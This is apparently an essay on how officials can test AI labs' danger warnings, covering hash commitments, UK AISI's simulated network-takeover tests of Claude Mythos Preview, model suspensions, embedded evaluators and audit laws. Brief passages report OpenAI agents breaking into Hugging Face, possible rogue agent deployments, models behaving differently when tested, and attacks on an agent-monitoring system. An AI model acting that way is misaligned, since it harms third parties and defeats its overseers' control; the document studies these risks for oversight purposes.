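Anthropic also published a "hash" for each of 15 documents describing flaws or attacks. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document or find a different document with the same hash. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that the company already had that exact text on 7 April.

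Until the documents are released, their hashes prove almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. The hashes gave the bank chiefs only one reason to believe the warning, which is that a company planning to bluff would be less likely to publish them. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. In mid-July the post still showed only hashes, which was within the deadline for any flaw reported since early March.

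Anthropic has since extended this method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. If it withdraws a claim, the hash stays in the ledger with a note of the withdrawal, so mistakes are harder to hide. This would have been useful in Peru, where Brady kept changing his prediction. However, the commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash, so a sceptic should rely on dated copies of the ledger that someone else has saved.

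### Did the evidence support the Mythos warning?

Independent tests followed within weeks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to takeover, that the institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

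This corroborated an important part of the warning, because the institute had built the network itself and did not have to trust Anthropic's tests. It still depended on Anthropic for access to the model, but poor access could hardly explain a successful attack. The results were still improving when the attempts reached their limit on computing power, so the model might have done better with more.

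The AI Security Institute's practice network had no defenders responding to the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A bank should count as well defended, so the success rate was weaker evidence of the bank chiefs' own risk than it appeared.

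Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved an industrial control system. The institute warned against reading much into this, because the model had got stuck in the office part of the network. In May the institute tested a newer version, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the company network could easily be luck. But anyone who had concluded from the April failure that industrial systems were safe would have had to drop that conclusion within weeks. The Decoder reports that the institute was already building harder tests with active defences.

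Anthropic's other claim, that its models had found thousands of serious flaws, needed different evidence. The company hired six security firms to check the reports and publishes the totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the November figures with the May figures (Anthropic, 2026), which cover only Mythos Preview. The November figures also include other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
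|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to software maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The firms confirmed nearly all the flaws they reviewed, but they work for Anthropic and do not review a random sample. The maintainers are more independent, since they gain nothing by repairing flaws that don't exist. Their 629 fixes are therefore better evidence of real flaws than the 6,009 confirmations, and Anthropic calls fixes the more reliable measure. Only 12 per cent of the reported flaws had been fixed by November, but repairs take a long time, so the low share is weak evidence about whether the rest are real.

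The dashboard also shows where the warning was exaggerated. The firms agreed with Claude's severity rating 88 per cent of the time overall, much as the contractors had in April. But they agreed on only 170 (56 per cent) of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, and rated most of the others one level lower. In April, Carlini and colleagues had projected over a thousand more critical flaws if the early agreement held. It held overall but not for the flaws Claude rated critical, so a minister should have discounted that projection.

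The main warning was still right. Mythos Preview could find serious flaws that people had missed and could, without help, carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Two months later, on 12 June 2026, the US government itself restricted two of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from other countries, to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the department acted on national security grounds and that Anthropic disabled both models late that night.

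According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the order required Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every customer. The company probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. The law firm advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish this. The government therefore caused the suspension, but Americans lost access because of how Anthropic responded to the order.

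On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, and said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. This was the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to an AI model.

Outsiders can tell from an order of this kind that officials were worried, but not why. They might have seen a frightening test result, or they might have been reacting to the company's own claims. In February the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute is a reason to ask for the evidence behind the June order, but it does not show that the danger was invented.

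The end of the suspension is also hard to interpret. Officials may have decided that the models were less dangerous than they had feared, that new safeguards were adequate, or that the suspension was doing too much harm. Only the first reason would mean that the warning had been false. Until the reason is known, the episode shouldn't count for or against the government's record.

A short suspension can be as hard to justify as a long one. In the earlier example, withholding a model for 18 days would lose only about 2 units, compared with 45 for a year, but it would also prevent only 18 days' worth of harm, so the action threshold would still be 45 per cent. A brief hold is easier to justify if an attack is likely within days, or if a test that could settle the matter will be ready before the hold ends.

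The order also did more harm than its wording implied, because it was written to restrict only foreigners but became a ban on everyone. A minister who wants a narrow restriction should first ask the company whether it can apply one.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. In September it designated the model Critical and gave it a limited release. UK AISI reported on Astra only later.

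OpenAI gave no all-clear in August and issued a warning only in September. Because both statements came from the same company, the second did not corroborate the first. SecureBio had brief access to Astra for biology tests, which could not confirm a claim about hacking.

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving its release because of internal tests. Outsiders could not check those tests, but OpenAI was giving up sales, which makes its warning more credible than the same warning from a rival. It is still weaker evidence than a successful attack demonstrated to independent specialists, because companies also delay unfinished products, and safety is a more flattering explanation.

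### Did costly measures wait for corroboration?

A cautious decision-maker might take modest, reversible measures at once and wait for independent evidence before taking drastic ones. The companies generally did take early, reversible measures. Anthropic and OpenAI added their biological safeguards months before the results of the laboratory trial, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before UK AISI published its tests. The companies could have relaxed any of these measures if the danger had proved small.

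Leaders also took costly measures without waiting for public corroboration. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own evidence, and as far as accounts show, the Commerce Department issued its order without any independent public test of the danger that prompted it. Both decisions may have been right, since OpenAI's leaders could examine the tests themselves and officials may have had secret evidence. But neither shows that leaders demand more proof from outsiders as the stakes rise.

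The Fable suspension also shows that a reversible measure can do harm. Anthropic could switch the models back on, but customers had still lost 18 days of access. The restriction on Mythos Preview took nothing away from the public, because the model had never been on general sale. It also helped defenders repair software in the meantime. Leaders may therefore find it much easier to restrict a model before release than afterwards, even if the evidence is the same.

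The speed of independent evidence also matters. UK AISI was able to publish a useful test of Mythos Preview in the month the model was announced, but the biology trial's results came out nine months after the release of Opus 4, when the companies already had newer models. If evidence about biology always arrives this late, a rule requiring it before safeguards are added would leave every new model unprotected for most of its useful life. A rule keeping safeguards in place until the evidence arrives could leave unnecessary safeguards on each model for just as long, because the wait would begin again with every release.

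The bank chiefs' position was closer to the minister's than the companies' was, because the bank chiefs heard a warning about a model they could not examine. But they did not have to decide whether Mythos Preview should exist or who should have it. They could have their own staff look for weaknesses and follow UK AISI's advice to organisations, which was to install security updates regularly, control access to systems and keep thorough logs. A bank could sensibly take those steps whether or not it believed Anthropic.

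## How can independent evidence be obtained when the method must stay closed?

Even if a laboratory never publishes its hacking tests, officials can find out a lot about whether its warning is true. They can have another team repeat the test, try the laboratory's method on cases with known answers, compare the laboratory's earlier predictions with what happened, or run the test in a setting where neither side can see the other's secrets. They can also send in an inspector who agrees to keep the method confidential.

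### Repeating the test with other people and tasks

Another team can test the claim with its own tasks, as UK AISI did when it tried Claude Mythos Preview on its own practice network. If the model takes over that network too, the claim is probably true for networks of that kind.

A failed repeat is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the second team may have been less able to draw out the model's abilities. The laboratory could help by sharing with the team, in confidence, one task that the model has already passed. If the team cannot reproduce that success, its failures on other tasks are weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

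### Blind trials on cases with known answers

Some warnings rest on a tool that only the laboratory has, such as one that reads a model's internal activity. Officials can measure how often the tool is right without learning how it works. They prepare a set of models, some with a hidden ability and some without, and the laboratory submits the tool's verdicts before the officials reveal which models were which. The planted-objective experiments tested human investigators in much the same way. To plant an ability, researchers can train a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, which also lets them confirm that the skill is there.

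Suppose 10 of 20 models have a hidden hacking skill, and the tool flags 8 of those 10 and 2 of the rest. Its estimated likelihood ratio is 4. But with so few models, at 95 per cent confidence, the true hit rate could be from 44 to 97 per cent and the true false-alarm rate from 3 to 56 per cent. The officials would need many more models, including many without the skill, to estimate the ratio precisely.

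As with planted flaws, even an excellent score may not carry over to skills that a model picked up in ordinary training.

### Committing in advance

A laboratory can publish the hash of a prediction and reveal the text later, as Anthropic did with its descriptions of software flaws. This proves that the laboratory wrote the prediction before seeing the result, but it doesn't show how many other predictions the laboratory made. With five yes-or-no questions, for example, a laboratory could publish a hash for each of the 32 possible sets of answers and later reveal only the correct set. The minister should therefore accept only one hashed prediction per question and insist that the laboratory reveal all of them on a fixed date.

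Companies can also commit themselves to claims about safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state such claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. OpenAI has agreed to a version of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
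- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

One example in the company's logs would refute the claim about internal use. Finding none would support it only to the extent that the logs were complete and Apollo knew what to look for.

### Running the test in a sealed environment

Evaluators also need to keep their test tasks secret, because a developer that receives the tasks could train on them. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but developers almost never do. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that no outside evaluator is known to have received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a test.

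Confidential computing is one way to obtain independent evidence while the method stays closed. The processor encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. MINT Research describes a live trial in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered private prompts inside such a system. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. A second trial, with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

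The hardware can also issue a signed record of the software it loaded. For anyone who trusts the chip and has checked the software, that record is good evidence that a particular model gave particular answers. It does not show whether the company will release the same model. To allow a check, the company could publish a hash of the weights and let a regulator compare it with the released version.

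A sealed environment doesn't improve a poor test. These trials were also fairly easy, because Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family and answering prompts takes far less equipment than attacking a network for hours. The technique is most useful when the two sides already agree on what to test and disagree only about who may see the materials.

### Letting an inspector in

These approaches can show what a model does, but they reveal little about what happened while the company was developing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development. Other risks depend on the company's procedures. For example, its monitoring may not cover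 every model its staff use, and outsiders cannot discover that gap by questioning the model.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun to receive such access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

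METR had published its own proposal the day before. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, to allow assessments to be published without long delays, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. In a private interview, an employee may admit to a doubt that they would not raise in front of a manager. If publication is delayed, the assessment may arrive after the company has released the model. And readers who don't know what the evaluators were unable to see may take the evaluators' silence on a subject as reassurance.

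In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. It will be able to sample versions of the model saved during training and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

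The terms vary between companies, as a comparison of two six-person teams shows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
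| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the text | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction keeps mistaken remarks out of its reports, but it means an employee's warning might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

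Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI may widen the access later, since it calls this a first phase.

Inspectors have already found things that outsiders could not have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. In another exercise, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

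Secrets can also leak through each inspector. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic security alerts, advice from outside experts and audits at least once a year. Attackers still stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

### How much should an inspector see?

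Apollo Research wants evaluators to have white-box access because a model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Apollo asks for the model's unedited written reasoning, its internal activations, permission to train it further, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company has a tool for making its model less aware of being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to use it too. More generally, outside evaluators should have the same kinds of access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

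The case for giving evaluators deeper access to a model is strongest for experiments they could not run otherwise. For example, Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning in one experiment, which an evaluator who can only send questions and read answers could not do.

But equal access does not guarantee independent evidence. If the outside team relies on the company's tool for suppressing test awareness, any fault in that tool will affect both sets of results. The team should build its own tool if it has the time, or at least test the company's tool on a model whose behaviour it already knows.

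Apollo Research also suggests that such sensitive work could take place in isolated environments, although researchers still have to work out the details. An evaluator could then run its own analysis on the activations and take away only the results.

### Access is not yet evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to all of these arrangements, because an inspector who has access may still not know what to look for. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The science of evaluation may not be ready either. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results become more variable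 as evaluators move from single models to groups of them.

The value of a clean inspection depends on how likely the inspector was to find a fault if there was one. In the earlier example, one warning raised the probability of danger from 10 to 31 per cent when the laboratory was 60 per cent likely to be reliable. Suppose an inspector then examines the laboratory's method and finds nothing wrong. The probability of danger rises to 55 per cent if the inspector had a 70 per cent chance of catching an unreliable method, but only to 35 per cent if that chance was 20 per cent.

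| Chance of catching an unreliable method | Danger after a warning | Danger after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 31% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 35% | 2.3% |
| 70% | 55% | 1.0% |

These figures assume that the inspector never rejects a sound method.

The minister can ask how well the inspectors catch faults, and companies can test this by planting some. For instance, a company could alter the scoring of a few old tests without telling the inspectors which ones. The minister would have much more reason to trust inspectors who caught 14 of 20 planted faults than inspectors who could only list the documents they had read.

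### Who chooses and pays the evaluators?

Evaluators depend on the companies they examine for access. According to Reuters, experts worry that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and without access it has little to offer its donors or customers.

A company could also exploit this choice without pressuring anyone. Suppose three evaluators each wrongly clear 20 per cent of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. If the company hired all three but published only the most favourable report, it could get an all-clear for 49 per cent of its dangerous models. Companies would find this much harder if they had to register each evaluation before it began.

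Evaluators also have financial ties to AI companies, and these vary widely. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier to withstand a dispute with any one company. Goodfire's position is more awkward because the main audience for its assessment will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but other evaluators might hope for a similar offer.

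More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its conditions would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the companies and from accepting payment that depends on their findings. The signatories also ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and the right to speak directly to a company's board. Several signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from these rules, which is a reason to examine the rules carefully, though most of the rules would make those signatories' own work easier to criticise.

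Some of Anthropic's current arrangements do not meet these conditions. Evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. If no review appeared, outsiders could not tell whether SecureBio had found a problem or had not finished. Reuters also reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

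### What rules and pledges require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. A company can choose an auditor it expects to be friendly, and the accord gives the government no legal power to demand the auditor's full report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four AI safety agreements as support for this pledge.

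California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has legal force but relies heavily on the companies' own accounts. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report on new models, including how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally. The public cannot obtain those incident reports and summaries through a records request.

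*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, explains that the law lets companies design their own safeguards and public bodies verify what the companies claim. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315). The report says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Both government and AI companies want the experts who could staff such a system. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

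California also turned to auditing laws in 2026. How useful any audit law is to the minister depends on who picks the auditor, who pays, and whether officials receive the full findings or only a certificate, which would be another conclusion the minister could not check.

The European Union has the strongest powers to obtain its own evidence. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, either when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access to the model and its source code, and can fine developers that refuse. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn the outcome without seeing the evidence. An accompanying code of practice also calls for tests that minimise the chance of a model deceiving the testers. Apollo Research wants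 official guidance to make white-box access part of that standard.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate urgent concerns. Escalation matters most for a capability warning, because an evaluator who discovers in January that a model can attack hospitals should be able to reach someone who can act before the March report. An agreement could name an official with security clearance whom the evaluator may contact without the company's permission.

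If none of this works, officials can go to court. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents that included the Hugging Face break-in. A court can order a company to hand over records that it would not voluntarily show an evaluator, but they would probably arrive too late to inform a decision about the model.

### When the government's method is secret

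Governments also keep methods closed. In August 2026, news reports described an unpublished White House framework for testing AI models. There is a respectable security argument for this secrecy. If the test tasks were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and hostile states could learn which weaknesses worry American officials and which attacks the tests would miss.

The objection is that the public would have to trust the government just as the minister has to trust the laboratory. If officials restricted a model because of a secret test, the company could not show that the test was faulty. If they cleared one, outsiders could not tell whether they had tested it thoroughly or given in to a company they favoured. Officials would also escape the criticism that exposes mistakes in published tests.

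The security argument justifies hiding the test tasks, but a government could still publish which harms it tests for, who conducts the tests, how a company can appeal and how often the tests have been wrong in blind trials. Cleared specialists from outside the testing agency could examine the rest and report to a legislative committee. The government could also let a company facing a restriction send its own cleared expert to examine the hidden material, much as the New Jersey judges let the defence examine TrueAllele's code.

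### Testing the decision-makers

Independent evidence is of little use to officials who misread it, so a further proposal is to assess whether they understand the reports they act on. A minister could misread "cannot rule out" as easily as a lay reader could misread "credible" in the reports on Curveball.

In a short assessment before the decision, someone who took no part in the tests could ask the minister what the laboratory measured, how often such reports are wrong and what result would reverse the recommendation. For practice, officials could read 20 old reports whose outcomes they do not know, give a probability of danger for each and receive a Brier score for accuracy. An official who gave 80 per cent to every report containing "cannot rule out" would discover the mistake before it affected a real decision.

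There are good reasons not to use this assessment to decide who can become a minister. That decision belongs to voters and parliaments, and whoever wrote the questions could mark reasonable scepticism as ignorance. A minister might also understand a report and still make a bad decision. The assessment is easier to defend as a check on whether the briefing is clear. If four out of five officials misunderstand the same sentence, the laboratory or the civil servants should rewrite it.
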